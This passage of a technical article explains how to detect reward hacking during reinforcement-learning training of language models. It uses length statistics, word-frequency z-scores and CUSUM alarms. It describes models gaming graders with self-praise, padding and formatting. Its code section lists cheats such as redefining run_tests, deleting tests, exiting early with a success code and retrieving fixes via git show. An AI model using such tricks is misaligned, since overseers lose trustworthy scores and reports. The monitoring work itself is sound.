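On Arena-Hard, GRPO added 1,172 tokens to the average answer of the 8B model, while GR3 added seven and scored higher. For the 4B model, GR3 matched GRPO's score with about a fifth of the growth. If the Arena-Hard judge favours long answers, that bias would have helped GRPO, which makes GR3's result more convincing. Most of GRPO's added length was therefore unnecessary for reaching its scores, although cutting its answers in half might still make them worse, because the two methods produce different text.

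The 4B model also shows how badly a judge's scores can mislead. Its Arena-Hard score rose 19 points after GRPO, but its length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell 6 points, so Arena-Hard alone would have made the run look like a great success.

The penalty that prevented this was tiny. For chat, Li and colleagues set α to 0.00133, so an answer twice as long as the group's average loses about 0.13% of its reward relative to one of average length. This was probably enough because GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain once most answers score close to the maximum reward of 1. A tiny keyword bonus can be enough for the same reason. This explanation would also fit the length curve under GR3, which rose early in training and fell later.

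Average response length depends on which prompts are included. Li and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model with ordinary GRPO. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, its average answer grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, its average answer shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. A developer should therefore track length on a fixed set of prompts.

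### Innocent reasons for longer answers

Responses sometimes get longer alongside real improvement. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08%, and responses got longer as the model began checking and revising its work. A 1.5B model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model improved from 28.67% to 39.33%, but its responses became slightly shorter.

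Growth can also come from the arithmetic of GRPO. The original version divides each response's contribution to the update by the length of that response, so every token gets a weight of

A_i / (number of tokens in response i),

where A_i is the response's advantage. Take a group of four answers in which only one is correct. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. Suppose that one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.005, but each token of the long one gets only −0.0005. The update discourages the short answer's wording ten times as strongly per token, so wrong answers tend to get longer. For correct answers the effect runs the other way, because the tokens of a short correct answer get more encouragement.

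Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a fix called Dr. GRPO. It divides by the same constant for every response, so each token in the two wrong answers gets the same weight. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Length rose with reward in both at first, but under GRPO it kept rising after reward growth had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented most of this later growth in length and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, so the bias isn't limited to GRPO.

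*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the bias shortens responses when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. The paper describes the effect as modest in GRPO, where correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of whole responses. So if length jumps after a developer switches to harder problems during a run, the new problems are a likely cause.

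Without the division by length, the covariance relation gives a simple prediction. If a share p of the answers to a prompt are correct and the reward is 1 for those and 0 for the rest, then

Cov(length, reward) = p(1 − p) · (average length of correct answers − average length of wrong answers).

Length should grow only if correct answers are longer than wrong ones. *Cliff* (2026) derives the same condition for GRPO and concludes that hacking through length doesn't occur. That conclusion holds when the reward checks correctness reliably and every token counts equally, but not when a reward model favours long answers.

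### When the reward pays for length

After seeing accuracy and length rise together, a developer might be tempted to reward length directly. Chen and colleagues tried this with

reward = length / maximum length + (1 if correct, −1 if wrong).

Under this formula, a correct answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one, but when all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by length. A wrong response that reaches the length limit earns 0, while one a tenth as long earns −0.9. Response length grew faster than with any other method Chen and colleagues tried, and accuracy fell as more responses hit the limit before reaching an answer. They conclude that length is a consequence of better reasoning and does not cause it.

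A model rewarded for longer outputs may add filler. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trained models to reason about charts, a reward for longer reasoning sometimes led to strings of blank lines or repeated text. A reward can also encourage length indirectly. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model trained to name the emotions in a video. Its reward depended on matching a reference list, and extra guesses raised the chance of a match, so the model wrote long lists of emotion words.

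### Hacks that make answers shorter

Researchers at Meta saw the opposite pattern in content moderation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correctly judging whether a post broke the rules. Over training, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and in many responses the model wrote almost nothing before answering "True" or "False". The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but mainly because a shorter explanation contains fewer statements that could be wrong. Counting errors per statement instead of per response would have removed this effect of length.

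*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a more abrupt case. A Qwen3 model was trained to reason about which of two research ideas would do better and then name one. After about 23,000 training steps, its outputs became very long and its reward collapsed. Length then dropped to nine tokens, just enough for a correctly formatted answer, and the reward recovered to its earlier level.

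Whether this is a clear case of reward hacking, as the paper claims, depends on what the reasoning was for. If the developers wanted only the final choice, answering in nine tokens with the same accuracy just saves compute. Meta's case is easier to classify because the researchers wanted explanations grounded in the moderation policy. An alarm that fires only when mean length rises would miss Meta's hack and go off during the Qwen2.5-32B run, when the model was getting much better at mathematics.

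### Length measures that say more than the mean

Splitting length by correctness helps separate these explanations. If wrong answers get longer while correct ones don't, GRPO's division by length is a likely cause, or the model may be writing longer attempts at problems it can't solve. If correct answers also get longer and accuracy stays flat, the extra text is probably padding. The split needs a trustworthy check of correctness, because splitting by a judge's scores instead would let the judge's length bias affect the measurement.

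The length bands of Singhal and colleagues don't require a correctness check, and a developer can compute them during training by comparing recent rollouts with those from the first few steps. Bands of 20 tokens are too narrow for a single step, because 256 rollouts spread over 20 bands would put only about 13 in each. Pooling several steps or using wider bands would help. If reward is rising overall but hardly at all within bands, the gains come mostly from longer responses.

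The share of responses cut off at the length limit matters because, as it rises, the mean length levels off even if the policy would have produced longer responses without the limit. Chen and colleagues saw the share of completed responses fall in the runs that encouraged length, and they recommend tracking it as a sign of quality.

The within-prompt correlation between length and reward can give the earliest warning. Pooling all the prompts can hide a preference for length, because hard questions tend to produce long answers and low rewards. For example, the 1.5B model that Chen and colleagues started from averaged 3,792 tokens when it was right on a mathematics test and 10,485 when it was wrong, but much of that gap may come from the difficulty of the questions. Under GRPO, only the within-prompt correlation affects training.

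In the simple model of training, dividing rewards by their standard deviation turns the covariance relation into

rate of change of mean length = correlation between length and reward × standard deviation of length.

If length and reward have a correlation of 0.72, as in the WebGPT reward model, and length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, length starts to grow at 36 tokens per unit of training. The correlation therefore predicts growth before any has happened. One step of the biography run supplies enough rollouts to estimate the average correlation to within about 0.13, so a value of 0.72 would stand out. Someone still has to read a few long and short answers to the same prompt to find out whether the longer ones deserve their higher scores.

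## What do word frequencies and formatting reveal?

A shift in the frequency of one word is easier to trace to its cause than a shift in response length. Almost any change in training can make responses longer, but few changes make a model write "goblin" more often. However, it is hard to know which of many thousands of words to count.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company first saw clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked how often it used particular verbal tics. It included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across a few of them and asked it to. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

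OpenAI writes that the prevalence did not look especially alarming at the time. It doesn't give the underlying rate, but a 175% rise from a low rate is easy to dismiss. A word that had appeared in one in 10,000 answers would now appear in fewer than three in 10,000. No evaluation had got worse, no training metric had spiked, and one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. The same rise is a full unit on a log-odds scale, where it would have stood out more.

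Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI split the count by the personality that users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

That located the habit but didn't explain it. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to outputs containing either word. As with length, comparing outputs within a task kept differences between tasks from affecting the result.

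The 76.2% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was, and OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures, and 21 flips of a fair coin would give at least 16 heads about once in 75 tries. The finding is convincing mainly because the counts from deployment had already pointed to the same personality.

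The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the word "goblin" also became more frequent without it, by nearly the same proportion. For a rare word, equal proportional growth means an equal shift in log-odds, which is what one would expect if training had made the model more inclined to write "goblin" in general. Later training probably reinforced this tendency. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

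| What OpenAI found | Where it looked |
| --- | --- |
| "Goblin" up 175% and "gremlin" up 52% | Deployed ChatGPT |
| 66.7% of goblins in 2.5% of responses | Deployed ChatGPT |
| Nerdy reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Outputs from reinforcement learning |
| Similar proportional growth with and without the Nerdy prompt | Samples taken over the course of training |
| Many examples containing creature words | Fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 |

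OpenAI says it made the findings from training only after the habit had been noticed in deployed models. The case shows that the rollouts contained the evidence, but not that anyone would have caught it there. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company resorted to telling Codex never to mention the creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that this instruction appeared twice in the published prompt.

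In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when such a habit spreads. They used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins under one system prompt, then counted mentions of goblins under others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it stayed mostly confined to the prompt used in training. They repeated the experiment with three more behaviours. In general, a habit stayed more confined when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

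Their measure subtracts the average rate under other prompts from the rate under the training prompt. It would make OpenAI's goblin mentions look confined to the Nerdy prompt, where the rate was much higher, even though the rate grew by nearly the same proportion everywhere. A developer who gives a reward under one system prompt should therefore count words under several system prompts, and with no system prompt, and compare the proportional changes.

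### Finding words that nobody has listed

A program can compare the frequency of every word in early and late rollouts, so nobody has to guess beforehand which words to check. The simplest comparisons work badly because subtracting the frequencies favours common words, and dividing them favours words that appeared once or never in the early rollouts.

A standard remedy is to use smoothed log-odds and divide by the standard error. Let y be the number of responses that contain a word, n the number of responses, and α a small constant that prevents division by zero. Then

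δ = ln[(y_late + α) / (n_late − y_late + α)] − ln[(y_early + α) / (n_early − y_early + α)]

SE² ≈ 1/(y_late + α) + 1/(n_late − y_late + α) + 1/(y_early + α) + 1/(n_early − y_early + α)

z = δ / SE.

Here δ measures how much the word's rate has changed, and z measures how clearly the change stands out from chance. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016) used a version of this method to compare the language around male and female streamers. That version keeps only the two variance terms that contain y. The other two hardly matter for rare words. It also sets α for each word from its frequency in a background corpus.

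Counting responses that contain the word is usually better than counting every occurrence. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) made the same choice when it looked for words that ChatGPT favours. A single response that repeats a word fifty times then counts once, and the result depends less on length. (It still depends on length to some extent, since a longer response has room for more different words, so comparing responses of similar length is safer.)

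Suppose a developer compares 2,560 early rollouts with 2,560 late ones and sets α to 0.5. Each set covers ten steps at the batch size of the biography run. The counts below are invented.

| Word | Early responses with the word | Late responses with the word | δ | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| important | 600 | 720 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| goblin | 2 | 20 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| zeppelin | 0 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

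Sorting by raw difference would put "important" far ahead, and sorting by raw ratio would put "zeppelin" first. The z-score correctly gives "zeppelin" a low score, but it still ranks "important" above "goblin", because a small change is easy to detect reliably in a common word. Sorting the words with a high z by δ puts "goblin" first.

A z of 3.1 is weaker evidence when the program has checked 20,000 words, since about 20 of them would score that high by chance. Most of the uncertainty about "goblin" comes from its two early appearances, so a larger early sample would help most. If the developer had sampled 25,600 responses from the starting model and found the word in 20, the early rate would be the same but z would be 7.4.

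As with length, both samples should use the same prompts. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) calculates z separately on two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower value, so a word ranks high only if it stands out on both. A developer could do the same with two kinds of task in a training run. Sixteen responses to one prompt also resemble each other, so the formula underestimates the error. A developer can correct for this by resampling whole prompts when estimating it.

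The same calculation could give a warning before any word has spread if the program compared high-scoring and low-scoring responses to the same prompts in the first few steps, rather than early and late rollouts. The covariance relation predicts that words more common in the high-scoring group will become more common overall. OpenAI made much the same comparison in its audit, but only for words it already suspected. This method needs enough examples of a word, so it would miss one as rare as "Tuesday" was in the planted-keyword runs.

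### Bold text, lists and what scorers prefer

Formatting is simple to count because it uses fixed symbols. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text in the formatting language Markdown. A careful script halves the count of double asterisks, because each bold phrase has one at either end, and skips blocks of code, because Python uses a double asterisk to raise a number to a power.

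Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how much scorers reward such symbols. For each type of formatting, they collected 200 responses that used it and paired each with a copy that differed only in having that formatting removed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a scorer preferred the formatted version, counting ties as half.

| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
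| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias, FsfairX after debiasing | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 |

An unbiased scorer would be near 50% throughout. FsfairX was strongly biased against emojis, so training against it would probably make them disappear, and a monitor that checks only for increases would miss this. The debiasing, which wasn't designed for formatting, strengthened the bias toward lists. Since the biases differ so much between scorers, running a test like this on the actual reward model before training would show which counts are likely to change.

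A small amount of data can bias a reward model towards particular formatting. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 preference pairs with all bold text removed. Adding about 500 pairs that favoured bold, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%. Adding the same proportion of pairs that favoured lists raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. Policies trained against the biased reward models used more of the favoured formatting, and the effect was stronger when training kept generating new responses from the current policy, as GRPO does.

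Newer judges still show these biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared Markdown with plain prose of identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of its five judges chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily reflect no preference.

People do seem to like formatting a little. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from a French website where people choose between answers from two models. After adjusting for which models had written the answers and for other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, so it would win about 54% of the time against an otherwise evenly matched answer. The bold text may not have caused the wins, but a mild preference among people and a strong one among judges would explain why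 training increases bold text beyond what readers want.

### Stock openings and self-praise

Counting first and last words reveals templates without a list of phrases to search for, but the counts are harder to interpret. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, for example, Qwen3-0.6B learned to open with "Unfortunately". The prompts contained sensitive facts that an honest assistant would disclose. In one, the assistant knew that a protest organiser's personal data had leaked to the company she was protesting against. When she asked how the protest was going, an honest reply could naturally begin with "Unfortunately, I must inform you". More frequent use of the phrase could therefore mean that the model had become more honest.

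The reward in these runs depended on a lie detector. The simulated labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, but a detected lie only about 12% of the time. Many of the answers that opened with "Unfortunately" were truthful, so the researchers suggest that the model had found a style that earned high rewards regardless of content. If so, deleting that opening from a sample of answers and rescoring them should lower the reward for both truthful and deceptive answers. Llama models had milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with an offer of more information. Both are common in chatbots, so only a comparison with the starting model can show whether training increased them.

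Self-praise is easier to interpret, because a claim that an answer is correct adds nothing to the answer. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on science questions, with Qwen3-32B judging the responses. They first trained some models to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for key words and phrases flagged 75.2% of these models' responses for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

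One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. An answer in the flagged style contained claims that the derivation was complete, that the text was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. A model that had learned from the larger model in a different way wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses without giving credit for mere claims. The average score for the whole set fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only 75.2% of the responses were regraded, so those lost an average of about 0.57 points each. For the other training method, the search flagged 1.7% of responses, and the average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This is about as strong as evidence from a phrase count gets, because the count picked out the responses and a separate check showed that their scores were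 undeserved.

However, the list of phrases is specific to this hack. In another run, the researchers generated the example answers without the instruction to maximise the score. Reinforcement learning then produced outlines that earned credit without the required content, and an outline need not contain any self-praise.

### Patterns in code

Hacks in code often leave literal traces, because the model has to use a particular function, file or command to cheat. Deng and colleagues built an environment in which the prompt tells the model that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but never shows the function. The model can write its own version, which the loophole check then runs. The reward is

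r = 0.5 · (1 if the code compiles) + 3 · (1 if it passes the real tests or the loophole check).

A correct solution and a successful hack both earn a reward of 3.5, but a text search for a definition of run_tests can distinguish them. Deng and colleagues label some responses as hacks even though they also contain a working solution, because these responses still show an intent to hack. Counting matches therefore measures how often the model attempts the exploit, which can be high even when most of its solutions work.

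Hacks in their second environment are harder to find with a text search. The task is to write the most minimalist code that passes the examples in the problem statement, and the loophole check runs only those examples. The hack has no telltale function name to search for. A script can look for the example answers copied into the solution, but it would miss code that handles the examples by some narrow rule.

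*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other known hacks, including deleting tests and ending the program early with a success code. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, lists solutions that read the answers from the test file. In *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained coding agents, models copied existing implementations from build folders or used "git show" to retrieve the official fix from the project's history. Most of these patterns also have innocent uses.

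| Hack | What to search for | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing the test function | A definition of run_tests | The model's own genuine tests |
| Hard-coding answers | Test inputs or outputs in the solution | Constants that the problem requires |
| Reading the answers | The test file's name in the submitted program | Rare in a final solution |
| Changing the tests | Edits or deletions in the test folder | A task that asks for new tests |
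| Ending early | A command that exits with a success code | The normal end of a script |
| Copying the fix | "git show", or copying from a build folder | Reading old code to understand it |

More precise searches can remove many false matches. An agent in EvilGenie may open the test file while debugging, for example, so the search should cover the submitted solution rather than the agent's whole log. A search for "git show" should count only commits made after the version the agent had to repair, since only those can contain the fix. If the model writes out its reasoning, a search can also look there for words such as "cheat".

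Hidden tests can help check the count. *EvilGenie* sets aside a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. A solution that passes every visible test but fails the hidden ones may be hard-coded or just wrong. If it also contains values copied from the tests, hard-coding is much more likely.

### Telling a habit from a hack

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the text needs to communicate. They propose measuring both the share of responses that contain the expression and the share in which a reader judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. These rates can differ, as OpenAI's search of the GPT-5.5 data shows. The search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Wu and colleagues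 also recommend finding candidate expressions in one sample and testing them in another, because any search of a large vocabulary will turn up some words by chance.

A habit may be harmless and unrelated to the reward. The best test is to edit the habit out of some responses and score them again, as Zhang and colleagues did with formatting. If the score doesn't change, the current reward doesn't favour the habit, though a reward may have favoured it earlier, since a model can inherit a habit through fine-tuning data. Comparing different responses to the same task, as OpenAI did, is less conclusive, because the responses with goblins may have been more playful in general, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playfulness. In that case, "goblin" spread because it appeared in playful responses, and removing the word from a response would hardly change its score.

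Showing that a rewarded habit also lowers quality requires a measure that doesn't share the reward's bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how reward can rise without quality. Most of the weight in the rubrics it analyses goes to things a response should contain, so a model can earn points with stock disclaimers, heavy formatting and lists of unchecked facts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives figures for one such case. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. A bias towards long answers can't explain the preference for the original model, because it would have favoured the trained one.

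By these standards, the self-praise in the science answers was a damaging hack, because the scores collapsed once claims stopped earning credit. The mentions of goblins were a rewarded habit. OpenAI presents no evidence that answers with goblins were less accurate or useful, and users who chose the Nerdy personality may well have enjoyed them. They were a nuisance mainly in places like Codex, where users hadn't asked for them.

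## How is a count turned into an alarm?

To turn a word count into an alarm, a developer has to know how often the word appeared before training, how much its rate varies from step to step, and how many other features the same program is checking. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace this kind of problem to factories of the 1920s and 1930s, where engineers wanted to know as soon as possible that a machine had started making bad parts. For a training run, the procedure goes like this:

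1. Choose the features to count.
2. Record a baseline rate for each one.
3. Compute every feature at every training step.
4. Smooth the results, so that one odd step matters less.
5. Raise an alarm when a smoothed value crosses a threshold.
6. Check whether the reward favours the feature.

Tracking several features helps because a hack can change them at different times. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, a 2026 paper on biomedical question answering, a model learned to search for evidence and write answers that a second model checked. With a strong checker, the reward levelled off at about step 50, answers became much shorter at about step 60, the model began searching less at about step 110, and text in other languages became common at about step 140. A developer who counted only foreign words would have noticed the problem about 80 steps later than one who tracked length.

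The simplest threshold is a fixed percentage change from baseline. Von Csefalvay recommends investigating if mean length changes by more than 30%, or its variance by more than 50%. This is reasonable for length, which can be estimated fairly precisely from a batch of rollouts, but it fails for rare words. A word that normally appears in 2% of responses would exceed its baseline by 30% in about a quarter of steps by chance.

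### A threshold for one keyword

Suppose that a keyword has a baseline rate of 2% and that each step produces 256 rollouts, as in the biography run. If the rollouts are independent, the expected number with the keyword is 256 × 0.02 = 5.12, with a standard deviation of

√(256 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.24.

Engineers traditionally set the limit three standard deviations above the mean, which is called a three-sigma limit. Here the limit is 5.12 + 3 × 2.24 = 11.8, so 12 rollouts with the keyword would raise an alarm.

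A normally distributed value crosses an upper three-sigma limit by chance 0.135% of the time, or about once in 740 steps. Small counts have a longer upper tail, and the exact binomial probability of 12 or more is 0.59%, or about once in 170 steps. The limit would have to be 14 for the probability to fall below 0.135%. False alarms are even more frequent for rarer words. In an example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, the average count is 1.88 and a three-sigma limit gives a false alarm about once in 79 checks.

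### Sixteen answers to the same prompt

The 256 rollouts aren't independent, because they are 16 answers to each of 16 prompts. If one biography of a footballer contains the word "goalkeeper", the other 15 probably do too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction for clusters like these. The effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With m = 16 and ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 4, so 256 rollouts carry as much information as 64 independent ones. The standard error of the keyword's rate is then √(0.02 × 0.98 / 64) = 1.75 percentage points, and the three-sigma limit rises from 4.6% of rollouts to 7.25%, or 19 out of 256.

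The higher limit delays the alarm, and the delay is longer for slower hacks. A rise from 4.6% to 7.25% is about half a unit of log-odds. A hack that spreads as fast as the planted word "forgotten" rises that much in two steps, one as fast as "feel free" in five, and one as slow as the three-part format in about 125.

Drawing more samples from each prompt hardly helps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that the effective number of samples per prompt cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is five in this example. Using more prompts is better. The same 256 rollouts spread over 64 prompts, four each, would be worth 160 independent ones.

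The 0.2 is an assumption, and ρ differs between features. It will be high for a word tied to the topic of the prompt and may be low for a verbal tic that can appear anywhere. Sixteen prompts are too few to estimate the error reliably from a single step. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews the statistics of clustered data, gives the usual minimum as about 50 clusters, below which standard errors tend to be too small. A practical alternative is to run the starting model on about 50 steps' worth of fresh prompts and measure how much the rate varies between batches, since that variation already includes the effect of clustering.

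### Watching 200 features at once

A program that checks 200 features at each of 400 steps makes 80,000 checks. If each check has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm, the program would raise about 108 false alarms on average in a run where nothing was wrong. If every feature were a rare word with the 0.59% probability calculated above, it would raise more than 470. Either way, people would soon stop investigating them. Correlations between features, such as length and the number of bullet points, wouldn't change these averages, but they would make the false alarms come in bunches.

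Two simple remedies are to raise the limit or to require the value to stay above it for several steps in a row. The table shows how each affects the keyword's limit and the number of false alarms, assuming normal distributions and independent steps.

| Rule | Limit for the keyword | Expected false alarms per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above three sigma once | 7.25% | 108 |
| Above four sigma once | 9.0% | 2.5 |
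| Above 4.85 sigma once | 10.5% | 0.05 |
| Above three sigma twice in a row | 7.25% | 0.15 |

The 4.85-sigma limit comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm, here 5%, by the number of checks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two less strict corrections. One of them, Holm's method, compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For 200 features, it gives nearly the same results as Bonferroni unless many of them have changed.

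The other is the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p_(i) ≤ (i / number of features) · q,

where q is the acceptable share, then raises an alarm for that feature and every one before it. This suits a hack that changes many words at once, as rewarding "Tuesday" did. However, when nothing has changed, each use of the method still has a chance of up to q of raising a false alarm. With q = 5%, running it at each of 400 steps could produce false alarms at 20 of them. Pooling the rollouts and running it every 20 steps would reduce that to about one.

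Requiring two high values in a row looks like the best trade-off in the table, since it adds only one step of delay and leaves the limit at 7.25%, but it relies heavily on the steps being independent. If the baseline was too low, or the prompts have changed, the value will be too high at every step, and a persistence rule gives no protection. The expected number of false alarms also rises from 0.15 to almost 3 if the chance of a high value at each check is 0.59% instead of 0.135%.

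*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) uses a persistence rule to monitor the model's internal activations rather than output statistics. The monitor measures normal variation over the first 50 updates. It intervenes only after a smoothed measure of how the activations have shifted stays above a threshold for several consecutive checks, and it stops once the measure falls below a second, lower threshold. Two thresholds are also useful for word counts, because a rate hovering near a single limit would repeatedly switch the alarm on and off.

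### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A three-sigma limit uses only the latest step. If the keyword's rate rises from 2% to 4% and stays there, each step looks unremarkable, but 20 such steps in a row would be very strong evidence. Smoothing is one way to use the earlier steps. An exponentially weighted moving average combines each new value x with the previous average:

average_t = λ · x_t + (1 − λ) · average_(t−1).

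With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the average settles at a third of that of the raw values, so the keyword's three-sigma limit drops from 7.25% to 3.75%. Smoothed values at neighbouring steps share most of their data, so two high smoothed values in a row are weaker evidence than two high raw values. CHERRL's five-step smoothing is centred on each step, so it would delay a live alarm by two steps while it waits for later data.

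The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. First express each step's rate as the number of standard deviations above the baseline, y_t. Then compute

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + y_t − k),

starting from zero, and raise an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the size of the smallest rise worth catching, so k = 0.5 suits a rise of one standard deviation. Ordinary variation adds a little at some steps and subtracts more at others, and C keeps returning to zero. After a real rise the additions outweigh the subtractions and C climbs. A second sum with the sign of y reversed detects falls, which matters for hacks like the one that shortened explanations in content moderation.

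The table shows an invented run with a baseline of 5.12 rollouts, a standard deviation of 4.48 (1.75% of 256), k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Step | Rollouts with the keyword | Standard deviations above baseline | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.54 | 1.99 |
| 7 | 11 | 1.31 | 2.80 |
| 8 | 14 | 1.98 | 4.29 |
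| 9 | 13 | 1.76 | 5.54 |

The alarm goes off at step 9, although no step comes near the three-sigma limit of 19 rollouts. The last zero is at step 3, which suggests that the rise began at about step 4. The average rate since then is 4.5%.

The textbook chapter gives the average number of steps before an alarm for a range of shifts. The first row is for no shift, where every alarm is false, so a larger number is better.

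| Keyword's true rate | Rise in standard deviations | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Moving average (λ = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0% | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 2.9% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 3.75% | 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 5.5% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 7.25% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and the moving average perform almost identically. Both catch a small, lasting rise much sooner than the three-sigma limit, which is slightly faster for large jumps. If the keyword spread as fast as "forgotten", it would climb from 2% to 7.25% in about six steps, and CUSUM would typically go off at about the same step as the three-sigma limit. CUSUM is more useful for hacks that spread slowly.

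One false alarm every 465 steps for each of 200 features would be too many, about 170 in a 400-step run. Raising h fixes this with a modest increase in detection delay. For independent, normally distributed values and k = 0.5, a result that Halme and Koivunen cite guarantees an average of at least e^h steps between false alarms for rises. The delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation grows by only about two steps for each unit of h, so cutting false alarms tenfold adds about 4.6 steps. Setting h to 11.3 gives an average of at least 80,000 steps between false alarms for each feature, or about one false alarm per run across all 200, and increases the average delay from 10 steps to about 23.

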